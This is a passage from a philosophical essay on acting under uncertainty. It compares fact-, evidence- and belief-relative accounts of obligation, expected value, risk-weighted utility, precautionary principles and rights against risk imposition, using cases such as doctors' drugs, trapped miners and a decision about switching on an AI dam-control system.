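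Zimmerman points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that every moral theory ranks a person's options, whether by their consequences, by how well they respect people's rights or by the virtues they display. The "best" option therefore need not be the one with the best consequences, and a utilitarian and a rights theorist both have to decide whether what a person ought to do depends on the facts, her beliefs or her evidence.

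Zimmerman gives an example in which each of the three views requires a different action. Jill, a doctor, can prescribe one of three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that the second would be, and the evidence available to her favours the third.

### Who holds which view

G. E. Moore defended the fact-relative view in 1912. Its best-known recent defender is Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, though he offers only a "qualified defense" and allows that a mixed view may be true.

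W. D. Ross held two of the views in turn. His 1930 book *The Right and the Good* assumes the fact-relative view. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, quotes a consequence of this view that Ross called "curious". If I promise to return your book by Friday and pack it carelessly, I have done my duty as long as it arrives, but if I pack it with great care and the post loses it, I haven't. In 1939 Ross switched to the belief-relative view, on which my duty is only to try to return the book, and he credited an article by H. A. Prichard with changing his mind.

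Graham classifies both Frank Jackson and Zimmerman as holding mixed views, although writers often present them as defenders of the evidence-relative view. Jackson combines the agent's beliefs about non-moral matters with the actual value of the outcomes, so strictly, his view makes duty depend on what she believes rather than on what her evidence supports. Zimmerman relies mainly on evidence, but he thinks the facts determine which options a person has.

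The belief-relative view is the hardest of the three to accept. Zimmerman objects that if it were true, believing an act was best would make it right, however vile the act. Anyone who knew the view was true would also have no reason to investigate her duties, because she would only need to consult her own opinions. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, defends the view and accepts that it implies Hitler acted permissibly in ordering genocide if he believed this was best. Spelman doesn't think this is a good reason to reject the view, but most people probably would. In the dam case, an official who had talked herself into thinking the system was safe would be obliged to switch it on. The serious candidates for what determines duty are therefore the facts and the evidence.

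### The drugs and the miners

The most influential argument for the view that duty follows the evidence comes from Jackson (1991). In his example, Jill is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. She knows from the literature that one drug will very probably relieve the condition without completely curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

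Jill should obviously prescribe the first drug. Yet it is the only one of the three that she knows isn't the best, because one of the other two is a perfect cure. If she ought to do what is in fact best, she ought to prescribe the cure, and she does wrong by playing safe.

Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, makes the same point with a case he credits to Donald Regan. Rising floodwater has trapped ten miners together in one of two shafts, and the evidence makes each shaft equally likely. The rescuers must close one of three floodgates before they can find out which shaft the miners are in.

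| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | Ten saved | All die |
| Close gate 2 | All die | Ten saved |
| Close gate 3 | Nine saved | Nine saved |

The rescuers ought to close gate 3, though they know that closing another gate would save everybody. Caution does more harm here than in Jill's case, where her patient keeps some of his rash. One miner will die whom the rescuers could have saved if they had known where he was.

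Both cases also rule out one version of the evidence-relative view, that people ought to do whatever is most likely to be best. This rule would favor closing gate 1, which has an even chance of being best, over closing gate 3, which has none. The rule is more dangerous in the dam case, where an official who followed it would choose Release despite a 37.5 percent probability of catastrophe. Release has a 62.5 percent chance of causing no flood, and it would then be the best option because it saves 20 more people than Repair.

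Zimmerman starts from the "probably best" version but calls it extremely rough. A review of *Living with Uncertainty* quotes a better one, on which a person ought to choose the option that is morally most reasonable for her to choose. Parfit says that, for consequentialists, this is the option with the greatest expected goodness, which depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

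### What a defender of the facts can say

Graham defends the fact-relative view mainly by separating wrongdoing from blame. In his example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All her evidence indicates that the switch will only turn on the light, but someone has connected it to a bomb, and twenty people die. Graham says that, on the fact-relative view, Chen acted wrongly but nobody should blame her. He compares her to someone who walks off with another person's jacket, mistaking it for his own identical one.

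This works quite well for Chen, who had no idea that she was doing anything wrong. It works less well for Jill, who knows before she acts that the safe drug isn't the best one. If the fact-relative view is true, she knowingly does wrong by prescribing it, and does so because she is careful. Zimmerman thinks conscientious people don't deliberately do what they believe to be wrong all things considered. According to Spelman, Graham replies that when we say Jill should prescribe the safe drug, we mean a pragmatic "should" rather than a moral one. But she should prescribe it because the alternatives might kill her patient, and that looks like a moral reason.

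A defender could say instead that some wrongs are worse than others. Prescribing the safe drug is a small wrong, and Jill commits it to avoid the risk of a much greater one. This gives the right advice, but the view is then hard to distinguish in practice from the evidence-relative one.

A more general complaint about the fact-relative view is that nobody can use it. Telling a doctor to prescribe whichever drug will work doesn't help if she doesn't know which one that is. Graham has a good answer. Someone who cares only about himself might believe that his well-being consists entirely of pleasure. When he is uncertain, he can estimate how much pleasure each option might bring and apply a sensible decision rule. He can use his theory of well-being this way without implying that his well-being depends on his evidence. Similarly, Jill can use a fact-relative moral theory to rank the possible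 outcomes, then apply a decision rule to the ranking.

I think this shows that the fact-relative view has some use, but not that it answers Jill's question. She wants to know which drug to prescribe, and on Graham's own account the answer comes from the last step, which depends on her evidence.

Even if "ought" has several senses, and the two sides are perhaps just using different ones, we still have to say which sense should guide a decision. Parfit accepts two kinds of rightness, one relative to all the morally relevant facts and the other to what the agent has reason to believe, and says that we should aim at the second when deciding what to do. Zimmerman and Graham disagree about the answer, but both insist that there is only one question. Suppose a well-informed friend told Jill that she objectively ought to prescribe one drug, subjectively a second and prospectively a third. She would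 reasonably ask which "ought" she ought to act on.

### When someone else knows better

Advice is the hardest case for the evidence-relative view. Suppose a pharmacist who knows which drug is the cure finds Jill about to prescribe the safe one. "You ought to give him this," he says, handing her the cure. He seems to be correcting a mistake about what she ought to do. But if what she ought to do depends on her evidence, then until he spoke she ought to have prescribed the safe drug, and his statement seems false.

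Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, sides with those who hold that duty follows the evidence, but he treats this as a challenge they have to meet. One reply is that advice concerns a decision the other person hasn't yet made. By the time Jill writes the prescription, she will have heard the pharmacist, and her evidence will favour the cure. So the pharmacist is right about what she ought to do when she acts.

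The reply is less convincing if the advice can't reach Jill, say because the pharmacist is stuck on a train with a dead phone. He might still think that Jill ought to prescribe the cure. But if she prescribed it on a hunch, we would think she had gambled with her patient's life, even though the patient was cured. An objectivist can say that she did the right thing recklessly, so the example doesn't settle the matter. It does suggest that the pharmacist's "ought" was persuasive in the first version largely because Jill could act on it.

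A related objection starts from Jill's aim, which is to cure her patient. She has no separate aim of acting in line with her evidence. If a laboratory could identify the two drugs in an hour, she would wait for the result. Waiting might seem pointless if her present evidence already settles what she ought to do.

The evidence-relative view can explain why she ought to find out more. Waiting is one of her options, and her present evidence supports it, since an hour's delay would do little harm and would probably lead to a complete cure. For the same reason, if a month of tests could show whether the simulation was right about the dams, the officials ought to run the tests before choosing. When nobody can find out any more, the goal of doing what is really best gives no further guidance. Parfit notes that we can't aim at the truth rather than at what we have reason to believe, because in practice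 we can't tell the two apart.

### If the flood would never have come

Suppose the officials choose Repair. During the year of delay, 20 people drown in ordinary floods. Engineers later discover that the simulated catastrophes came from a programming error in the simulator, and that the original system would have run safely for ten years. Was the delay a mistake?

In this story, the engineers examined the original system and established that Release would have caused no flood and saved 20 more people. Their examination matters because ten dry years under Repair wouldn't have shown that the delay was unnecessary. We would also expect dry years if the repair had prevented a flood.

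On the fact-relative view, the officials acted wrongly, although they may be blameless. On the evidence-relative view, they did what they ought to have done, because the later discovery doesn't change what they had reason to believe when they chose. The second verdict seems better to me. At 37.5 percent, the delay would probably be unnecessary, and the officials could have known this when they ordered it. An authority that counted every such case as a mistake would soon stop taking precautions, including the ones that prevent floods.

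Afterwards, one of the officials might naturally say "We should have switched it on", which seems to support the other verdict. Spelman discusses similar remarks using the example of Amanda, who sees smoke coming from a hotel room and pulls the fire alarm. An evildoer has rigged the alarm to set off a bomb, which kills several people, whereas the fire would have killed nobody. We might say later that she shouldn't have pulled the alarm, but it would be strange to say that she had violated a moral obligation. Spelman concludes that "should", unlike "moral obligation", can refer to what would have been best. An objectivist might answer that "violated an obligation" sounds wrong only because it sounds like blame. Either way, the remark about switching the system on is consistent with having chosen well.

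The officials still owe the relatives of the 20 people who drowned an explanation, and on the evidence-relative view they can give one without admitting wrongdoing. But whether that explanation is adequate depends on how well they used their evidence. If a competent reviewer could have found the programming error in an afternoon and nobody asked for a review, the failure to check was a mistake, and would have been one even if the simulation had turned out to be correct.

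### Whose evidence counts

The view depends on what counts as available evidence. If the report on the simulation is lying unopened on the operator's desk, it is surely available to her. Zimmerman describes his doctor as not fully using the evidence available to her, so on his account evidence still counts when someone ignores it. The operator therefore ought not to choose Release, just as if she had read the report.

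The report isn't available to her if the modellers have locked it in a safe and deny that it exists. Most real cases fall between that and a report on her desk, such as a report on a shared drive with 4,000 others. A reasonable test is whether she had some reason to look for the report and could have found it in time, with little effort compared with what was at stake. When 10,000 lives are at stake, she would have to do a good deal of searching.

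Hiding the report doesn't make it all right for her to choose Release, because she still has no positive evidence that the system is safe. If someone gave her convincing but forged results from years of successful trials, her evidence might favour Release, and on the evidence-relative view she ought then to switch the system on. The forger, who knows the truth, ought to stop her. When two people have different evidence, one can have a duty to do something that the other ought to prevent.

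When experts disagree, the operator's evidence includes the disagreement. Suppose she consults ten experts whom she has equal reason to trust. Four put the probability of the flood under Release at 70 percent, and the other six put it at 1 percent. If she follows the majority, she will treat Release as nearly safe. The average of the ten estimates is about 29 percent (0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.01). Averaging is crude, and she would do better to find out why the experts disagree. Until she does, it would be unreasonable for her to act as if the four were certainly wrong.

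### Doubt about the facts and doubt about morality

The experts might also agree about the flood but disagree about whether it is permissible to impose that risk on the valley. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) argues that moral doubt of this kind should affect our choices very differently from doubt about the facts. In one of his examples, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, but she recently kept arsenic in a similar one. In another, Martha wants a steak and, having studied the arguments about eating meat, is nearly, but not completely, sure that it is permissible. Both women are in fact right, and both have a safe alternative. Weatherson thinks that Carla acts wrongly if she uses the sweetener, but that Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak.

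The simplest principle that would condemn Martha is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Weatherson shows that someone who is certain of this principle can't coherently remain unsure whether eating steak is wrong. If she thinks it might be wrong and knows that eating vegetables is permissible, the principle implies that eating steak is wrong. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable to be unsure.

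Weatherson's main argument concerns motives. Carla would leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha has already considered the cow's interests and concluded that they don't make it wrong to eat the steak. If she refused it just to be safe, her motive would be to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this "moral fetishism". A good person jumps into a river because a child is drowning, and doesn't also need to think that jumping in is the right thing to do.

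The obvious reply is that people sometimes make great sacrifices to do what is right, and we admire them for it. Weatherson suggests that they are really moved by something more specific, such as justice or someone's welfare, but he admits that his answer isn't fully satisfying. Zimmerman takes the opposing view. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (Bykvist, 2018) summarises it as the view that moral obligation depends on evidence about values as well as evidence about empirical facts. On that view, an official with good reason to suspect that a 1 percent risk violates the residents' rights ought to take that possibility into account, even if she thinks it probably doesn't.

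Weatherson replies that defenders of such views disagree about how to handle moral doubt. Some recommend the option most likely to be permissible, and others the one with the highest expected moral value. Someone who is unsure which rule to follow needs a further rule, and she can be unsure about that one too. At some point a theory has to judge people by a standard they may not accept.

The distinction is useful even to people who reject Weatherson's conclusion. He discusses a medical school dean whose ethics committee has ten members. All ten approve of one research plan, but four consider the other a moral catastrophe. Weatherson says the dean's response should depend on why they object. If they know something about the plan's effects that the dean doesn't, he would be taking a factual risk by ignoring them. If they know only what he knows but hold a different theory of what makes acts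 wrong, their disagreement shouldn't change his decision.

The dam officials can ask the same question of anyone who objects to Repair. An engineer who says that nobody has tested the repaired system in a severe storm is giving them evidence about the flood, and they may need to raise the 1 percent. A colleague who accepts the 1 percent but says that nobody may impose that risk without the residents' consent is making a moral argument, which they have to assess on its merits.

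They can't avoid doing so by choosing whatever is morally safest. Martha can order tofu, which everyone agrees is permissible, but Weatherson notes that public policy rarely offers such a safe option. The option Never may look safe, but it leaves 200 people to drown in ordinary floods.

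## Weighing probability against stakes by expected value and precaution

Those 200 deaths are almost certain, while the 10,000 deaths from Release or Repair are only possible. To compare the options, the officials must weigh how likely the great flood is against how many people it would kill. The standard method is to maximise expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

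If value means lives saved minus lives lost, and Never counts as zero, the options score as follows:

- Release: 200 − 0.375 × 10,000 = −3,550
- Repair: 180 − 0.01 × 10,000 = +80
- Never: 0

With the raw estimate of 70 percent, Release would score −6,800, but the ranking would be the same. As before, Release (switching the system on now) beats Never (leaving it off for good) only if the probability of the flood is below 2 percent, so Release would still be worse even if the corrected estimate of 37.5 percent were eighteen times the true probability.

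The choice between Repair and Never is much closer. Repair breaks even at a risk of 1.8 percent, so a small error in the 1 percent estimate could reverse the result. If that estimate were corrected in the same way as the 70 percent, it would rise to 3 percent, Repair would score −120, and Never would be the best option. The officials can reject Release using a very rough forecast, but they need a good one to choose between Repair and Never.

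### The case for expected value

Like the rescuers in the miners' case, someone who maximises expected value will often pass over the option most likely to turn out best. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, gives the example of buying a fire extinguisher, which is sensible even though you will probably never need it. He complains that climate scientists focus on telling people what is likely to happen, when something unlikely may matter more.

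A common argument for expected value is that an authority that used it for thousands of unrelated decisions would almost certainly save more lives than one that used another rule. But the valley can be destroyed only once, and the officials can't make up for its loss by choosing well in later cases.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, accept that the long-run argument is not enough and offer others. In one of them, 1,000 people are stranded on an island, and a pirate captain offers either to rescue one of them, chosen at random, or to draw a ball from an urn of 100 and rescue everybody if it is ball number 1. The draw has a 99 percent chance of saving nobody. Suppose the captain instead assigns ten people to each ball and rescues the ten whose ball he draws. Each person still has a 1 percent chance, so nobody has any reason to mind the change, but the draw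 is certain to save ten people, which is clearly better than saving one. If the two draws are equally good, the original gamble was also better than rescuing one person for certain.

The same reasoning applies to Repair. A 1 percent chance that all 10,000 residents die gives each of them the same prospects as a lottery in which exactly 100 of them die. Including the 20 who drown during the year of delay, Repair is equivalent to 120 certain deaths, compared with 200 under Never. This should persuade a utilitarian, who counts each person's death equally whether or not others die too, but it will not persuade someone who thinks it is especially bad for everybody to die together.

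### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Many people would refuse to risk a whole valley for an average gain of 80 lives. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, thinks such caution can be reasonable. On her view, a rational choice depends on how much one values each outcome, how likely each is, and how much weight one gives to the worse possibilities compared with the better ones. Expected value reasoning does not allow people to differ on this last weight.

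Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement on it. For an option with two outcomes, the formula is

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 50 percent chance of doing better counts for only 25 percent. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, applies this to a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Somebody who values every dollar equally but has this attitude to risk would value the toss at $25 instead of $50.

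Under Repair, the worst outcome is 180 − 10,000 = −9,820, and there is a 99 percent chance of avoiding the flood. The square of 0.99 is 0.9801, so Repair scores

−9,820 + 0.9801 × 10,000 = −19

which puts it just below Never. Squaring gives the flood a weight of about 2 percent instead of 1 percent, and that is enough to outweigh the 180 lives saved. The table compares the two methods, and also shows the worst that can happen under each option.

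| Option | Expected value | Risk-weighted value, r(p) = p² | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −3,550 | −5,894 | −9,800 |
| Repair | +80 | −19 | −9,820 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An official with this attitude to risk would accept Repair if the engineers could reduce the risk to 0.9 percent, half the risk that expected value allows.

Buchak argues that expected utility is too strict mainly by pointing to choices that seem sensible but violate it. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from each. Expected utility therefore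 requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11 percent chance of $1 million as well, however much they value the money. Buchak's rule allows both of the common preferences, because only the certain $1 million guarantees that people won't end up with nothing.

Defenders of expected utility usually explain caution about money by saying that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. Someone who counts every life equally can't explain caution about lives this way, because she thinks the ten-thousandth death is as bad as the first. Any caution she has about lives must come from her attitude to risk.

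Officials are also choosing for other people, which Buchak argues requires more caution than choosing for oneself. If we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". She compares this to driving a carpool with broken back seatbelts. The driver would need the passengers' permission to set off without fixing the belts, but not to fix them and arrive late. Buchak tentatively suggests that giving the worse half of the possibilities five times the weight of the better half is about as cautious as one can reasonably be. This corresponds roughly to r(p) = p^2.5, which would lower Repair's score to −68.

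This matters most when the people at risk can't be consulted. In Buchak's simplified climate example, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5 percent chance of extreme warming, valued at −10,000, and a 95 percent chance of a benefit valued at 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of extreme warming to 1 percent but forgoes the benefit. Expected value narrowly favours unrestricted emissions, at −25 compared with −100 for limiting them. The more cautious weighting clearly favours limiting emissions, at about −248 compared with −764 for leaving them unrestricted.

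However, the carpool differs from the valley in how much harm caution can do. A passenger who waits half an hour has little to complain about, but someone who drowns in an ordinary flood because the officials chose Never loses as much as anyone could in the great flood. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. When caution itself leads to deaths, people are probably entitled to complain about it too.

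### Is it irrational, or unfair?

*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) agrees with Buchak that expected utility is too restrictive, but objects that her rule violates Betweenness, which it defines as the requirement that anyone indifferent between two options should be equally happy with a random choice between them. The person who values the coin toss at $25 doesn't care whether she gets the toss or $25 in cash. If another coin decides which of the two she gets, she has a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of $25 and a 1/4 chance of $100. By Buchak's rule, this is worth only $18.75 to her, so she would pay more than $6 to avoid a random choice between two things she likes equally, though it is hard to see what she would gain.

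The unfairness charge seems more serious to me for decisions like the one about the dams. If ordinary floods endanger everyone equally, each resident has a 2 percent chance of drowning over ten years under Never. Under Repair, her chance of dying is 1.2 percent, made up of a 0.2 percent chance of drowning during the delay and a 1 percent chance of dying in the great flood. A resident who only wants to survive will prefer Repair however cautious she is, because she will either live or die, and Repair makes living more likely. An official who chose Never because Repair scores −19 would override a preference that all 10,000 residents share, and on average 80 more of them would die.

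Buchak can avoid this result because her climate argument starts from individuals. She asks what each person would prefer, given that person's attitude to risk, and then weighs those preferences against each other. If the officials did the same for residents who cared only about their own survival, they would choose Repair. The score of −19 comes from being cautious about the total number of deaths, which needs a separate defence. Even a person-by-person approach can face a problem when attitudes to risk differ. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) discusses Simon Blessenohl's dilemma, in which we seem forced at times to choose either an act that everyone ranks below some alternative or one that is sure to turn out worse than some alternative. The article proposes resolving it by considering the complaints that individuals could make.

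An official could defend caution about the total by pointing out that the great flood would also destroy a community, leaving nobody to rebuild it. This is a good reason, but it concerns how bad the flood would be, so expected value can account for it. At a 1 percent risk, Never becomes the better option if losing the whole valley is worse than 18,000 separate deaths. Anyone who thinks it is should defend that number openly, where the residents can dispute it, instead of building it into a function of the probabilities.

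### Precaution as a rule

Treaties and environmental laws often replace this kind of weighing with a precautionary principle. Buchak distinguishes a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to forgo precautions. An official therefore can't justify ignoring the simulation on the grounds that nobody has proved it right, but she still has to decide which precaution to take. Under the strong version, if we can't rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it.

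The usual objection to the strong version is that precautions carry risks too. In the dam case, every option causes or risks deaths. If 200 deaths count as serious harm, the principle forbids both Never and Release. It also forbids Repair, which involves 20 deaths and a chance of 10,000 more. A usable principle needs a reason to count some of these harms more than others, and philosophers have proposed several.

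**Maximin**, the simplest rule, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the dam case this is Never, even if the chance of the flood under Repair were one in a billion. The result is stranger if Never isn't available, perhaps because a court has ordered the authority to use the system. Maximin then selects Release over Repair, because the worst case is the great flood either way and the system saves 20 more people under Release. It makes no difference that one flood is 37.5 times as likely as the other.

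Buchak treats maximin as the extreme case of risk aversion, which gives no weight to the possibility of doing better than the worst outcome, and she rejects it as unreasonable. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) constructs a less crude version that gives infinite weight to the worst outcome but also counts improvements elsewhere. Unlike classic maximin, it can therefore rank the less likely of two otherwise identical disasters higher. It still wouldn't favor Repair here, because the worst outcomes differ by 20 lives and the infinite weight makes that difference decisive.

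**Gardiner's conditions** limit when decision-makers should use maximin. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapts them from John Rawls in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and the other options must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes count, which rules out objections based on far-fetched disasters that a precaution might cause.

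The great flood is unacceptable, and a sceptic about the simulation might say that the probabilities are unreliable. But the officials can't be indifferent to gains above the minimum, as Gardiner's principle requires, because those gains are the lives the system would save from ordinary floods. So the principle doesn't support Never, though it would if the system only made the dams cheaper to run. This limit seems right, but it means that the principle gives no answer when both action and caution lead to deaths.

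Steel's version addresses the objection more directly. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

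Suppose the officials adopt the rule "avoid anything that might kill hundreds of people". It rules out both Release and Never, so it fails the consistency test and they have to revise it. The rule "avoid any option with more than a 2 percent chance of destroying the valley" rules out Release and permits both Repair and Never. Repair is then the more efficient choice, because its delay leads to 20 deaths and Never leads to 200. Steel's approach gives a sensible answer and explains what was wrong with the first rule, but the answer depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 percent would have led the officials to Never. They still need a reason for choosing one threshold over another, and the obvious ways to find one are to compare the harms that result from different thresholds, as expected value does, or to ask what risks people have a right not to face.

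The philosopher Hans Jonas, who worried about technologies that could ruin humanity's future, proposed a "pragmatic rule to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Rendall 2017, *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*). **Jonas's rule** applies only to well-grounded possibilities of disaster, not to fearful fantasies, but it applies even if the hopes are equally well grounded. Jonas argues that we should act on the bad forecast because we couldn't recover if it came true, not because it is more likely.

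Rendall defends this on consequentialist grounds, although people usually read it as a rival to cost-benefit analysis. If the stakes are enormous and our predictions are poor, we may get better results by ruling out certain gambles in advance than by calculating each time, because when we calculate we might rationalize taking one. He thinks this works only if the list of prohibited gambles is short. Jonas included nuclear reactors as well as nuclear weapons, and also wanted to avoid any risk to "the essence of man", which could prohibit almost anything.

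The rule handles the risks of precaution well when only one option could lead to irreversible disaster. If we treat the valley as Jonas treats humanity, the rule favours Never, even over Repair, because Never results in 200 deaths but leaves a living community. The rule gives no guidance when both options could lead to such a disaster. Suppose engineers discover that one of the old dams has a 3 percent chance of bursting and killing everybody unless the AI system controls the water level. Officials then have well-grounded reasons to fear disaster either way, and must ask which disaster is more likely. Rendall accepts this for climate change. Cutting emissions could conceivably lead to a depression, militarist governments and nuclear war, but we have much better reasons to think that high emissions are dangerous. So even someone who defends a rule against gambling needs rough probabilities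 to apply it when both options could be disastrous.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

Expected value has its own problem when a probability is tiny and the stakes are vast. The best-known example is Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that we should try to believe in God, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs whatever we might lose by believing. Rendall reviews the standard objections. If I go for a hamburger instead, there is still some chance that I will end up believing, and any fraction of infinity is infinite, so going for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. There is also some chance that a jealous god exists and punishes Pascal's kind of believer for ever. Once the stakes are infinite, the calculation can't favour one option over another.

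The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result about climate change. His argument relies on "fat tails", probability distributions where extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. If their badness grows faster than their probability shrinks, even very unlikely extremes dominate the calculation. Broome reports some scientific support for this concern. In the scientific assessment of the time, more than half of the published estimates put the chance of eventual warming above 6.7°C at more than 5 percent if greenhouse gas concentrations doubled. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that if we accepted Weitzman's reasoning, we would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about countless possible catastrophes.

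Broome objects that there must be a limit to how bad things can get for a finite species on a finite planet. He also doubts that catastrophe dominates the calculation if we count only the people it would kill. A 1 in 100 chance of billions of deaths is equivalent in expectation to tens of millions of deaths, and the climate change that is likely anyway will kill about that many. Catastrophe would dominate if we also counted the tens of trillions of people who might never exist. But many people think adding people to the world is neither good nor bad, and if they are right, it is unclear why those missing lives should count.

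Rendall doubts that Weitzman meant the losses were literally infinite. If losses are finite, probabilities matter again, and it can be reasonable to act on a theory one thinks is probably false. In an example based on Rendall's, a homeowner consults two advisers about the risk of fire. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first is right, who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, and a 40 percent chance that the second is right, who puts it at 1 in 1,000. A policy that pays $500,000 costs $200 a year. Her expected payout is $230 a year, so she should buy it, even though she thinks the first adviser is probably right and the expected payout on his figure is only $50.

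Part of the problem remains even when the stakes are finite. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes someone with a year to live. The devil offers her a 99.9 percent chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1 percent reduction in her chances, then a thousand, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. If she had stopped after ten, she would have had a 99 percent chance of ten billion years.

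The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present this as a dilemma. If we approve of every trade, we are reckless, because we will give up any certain good for a minuscule chance of something large enough. Refusing even one trade is timid, because it means that at that point no improvement, however vast, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. The only alternative is to deny that a series of improvements leaves us better off than we were at the start, which is even harder to believe.

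A surprisingly strong argument supports recklessness. Suppose you can either save one person for certain or take a 2 percent chance of saving 99. On a distant planet that you can't affect, there is a 2 percent chance that nobody will be saved and a 1 percent chance of each number from 1 to 98. Your gamble would succeed exactly when nobody is saved there. If you play safe, the total saved across both planets has a 2 percent chance of being 1 and a 1 percent chance of being each number from 2 to 99. If you gamble, it has a 1 percent chance of being each number from 1 to 98 and a 2 percent chance of being 99. The only difference is that gambling moves 1 percent of the probability from a total of 1 to a total of 99. Gambling is therefore better overall, and since you can't affect the other planet, it seems it must also be better here. The same construction works for probabilities as small as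 you like.

The argument is not conclusive, because it assumes that we can ignore uncertainty about distant places we can't affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows that, for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, this assumption conflicts with the principle that we should prefer a gamble with better chances of good outcomes. Aversion to risk isn't a reliable solution either. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can favour bringing human extinction forward, since a long future might turn out terribly. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that it might be better to reduce those future dangers directly.

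### Where the dam case stands

None of this helps a defender of Release. A flood with a probability of 70 percent, or 37.5 percent, is likely enough to matter even without astronomical stakes. Even someone who treats every probability below one in a million as zero must take it seriously.

The problem appears later, once precautions have reduced the risk. Suppose the engineers can keep improving the system, and each further year of work leads to 20 more deaths in ordinary floods but cuts the remaining risk to a tenth of its previous level. The table shows the expected number of lives another year of work would save, for the valley's system and for a different system whose failure would kill all 8 billion people on Earth.

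| Effect of another year's work on the risk | Expected lives saved if failure kills 10,000 | Expected lives saved if failure kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 percent to 0.1 percent | 90 | 72 million |
| From 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent | 9 | 7.2 million |
| From 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 0.00009 | 72 |
| From 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 billion | 0.000009 | 7.2 |

In the valley, expected value favours continuing for one more year, at the loss of 20 lives, but not for a second. For the global system, it favours continuing until the risk is one in a billion, and for much longer if future generations count. By then, 20 people are dying each year to change the probability by an amount nobody could detect.

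The calculation probably exaggerates what the last few years of work would achieve. When a calculated risk is that small, the main danger is the one Ord and colleagues describe, a flaw in the safety argument itself. More work of the same kind may lower the calculated risk without reducing that danger. The engineers would do better to spend the year looking for an independent safety argument.

Developers might decide that a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people is too small to bother with. That may be reasonable for a single system, but if 1,000 developers each release a system with an independent risk of that size, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 1,000, or about 8 million expected deaths. Ignoring risks below a threshold is therefore safe only if somebody also keeps track of the total risk.

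## How duties, rights and virtues treat a chance of harm

In an expected value calculation, a 1 percent chance of killing someone counts as a hundredth of a death. People who believe in a right not to be killed need another way to treat that chance, because they don't think benefits to others simply cancel the right. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) raised a question for every theory of natural rights: if causing a particular harm would violate someone's rights, how small a probability of causing it would also violate them?

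One view is that imposing any probability of harm on someone violates their rights. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a case that seems to support this. A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and B never finds out. A hasn't hurt or frightened B, yet the act has the usual marks of a rights violation. A's enjoyment couldn't justify it, however great, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him. This suggests that B has a right against the risk itself.

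But a right against every risk would forbid nearly everything. If I make toast, there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that I will start a fire that kills my neighbour. The officials couldn't send an inspector to the dams, because she might run somebody over on the way. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two replies. A rights theorist can say that only risks above some threshold violate rights, or that rights are not absolute and people who infringe them owe compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the problem seems to rule out a right against risk unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies.

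### Paying for the risk

The second solution relies on the plausible idea that infringing a right is sometimes permissible. In an example Smith takes from David McCarthy, someone suddenly falls ill and can survive only by taking medicine from your stockpile, with no time to ask. He infringes your property right but does nothing wrong, and presumably he should pay you back. On this view, the toast-maker also infringes his neighbour's right and owes him a tiny sum.

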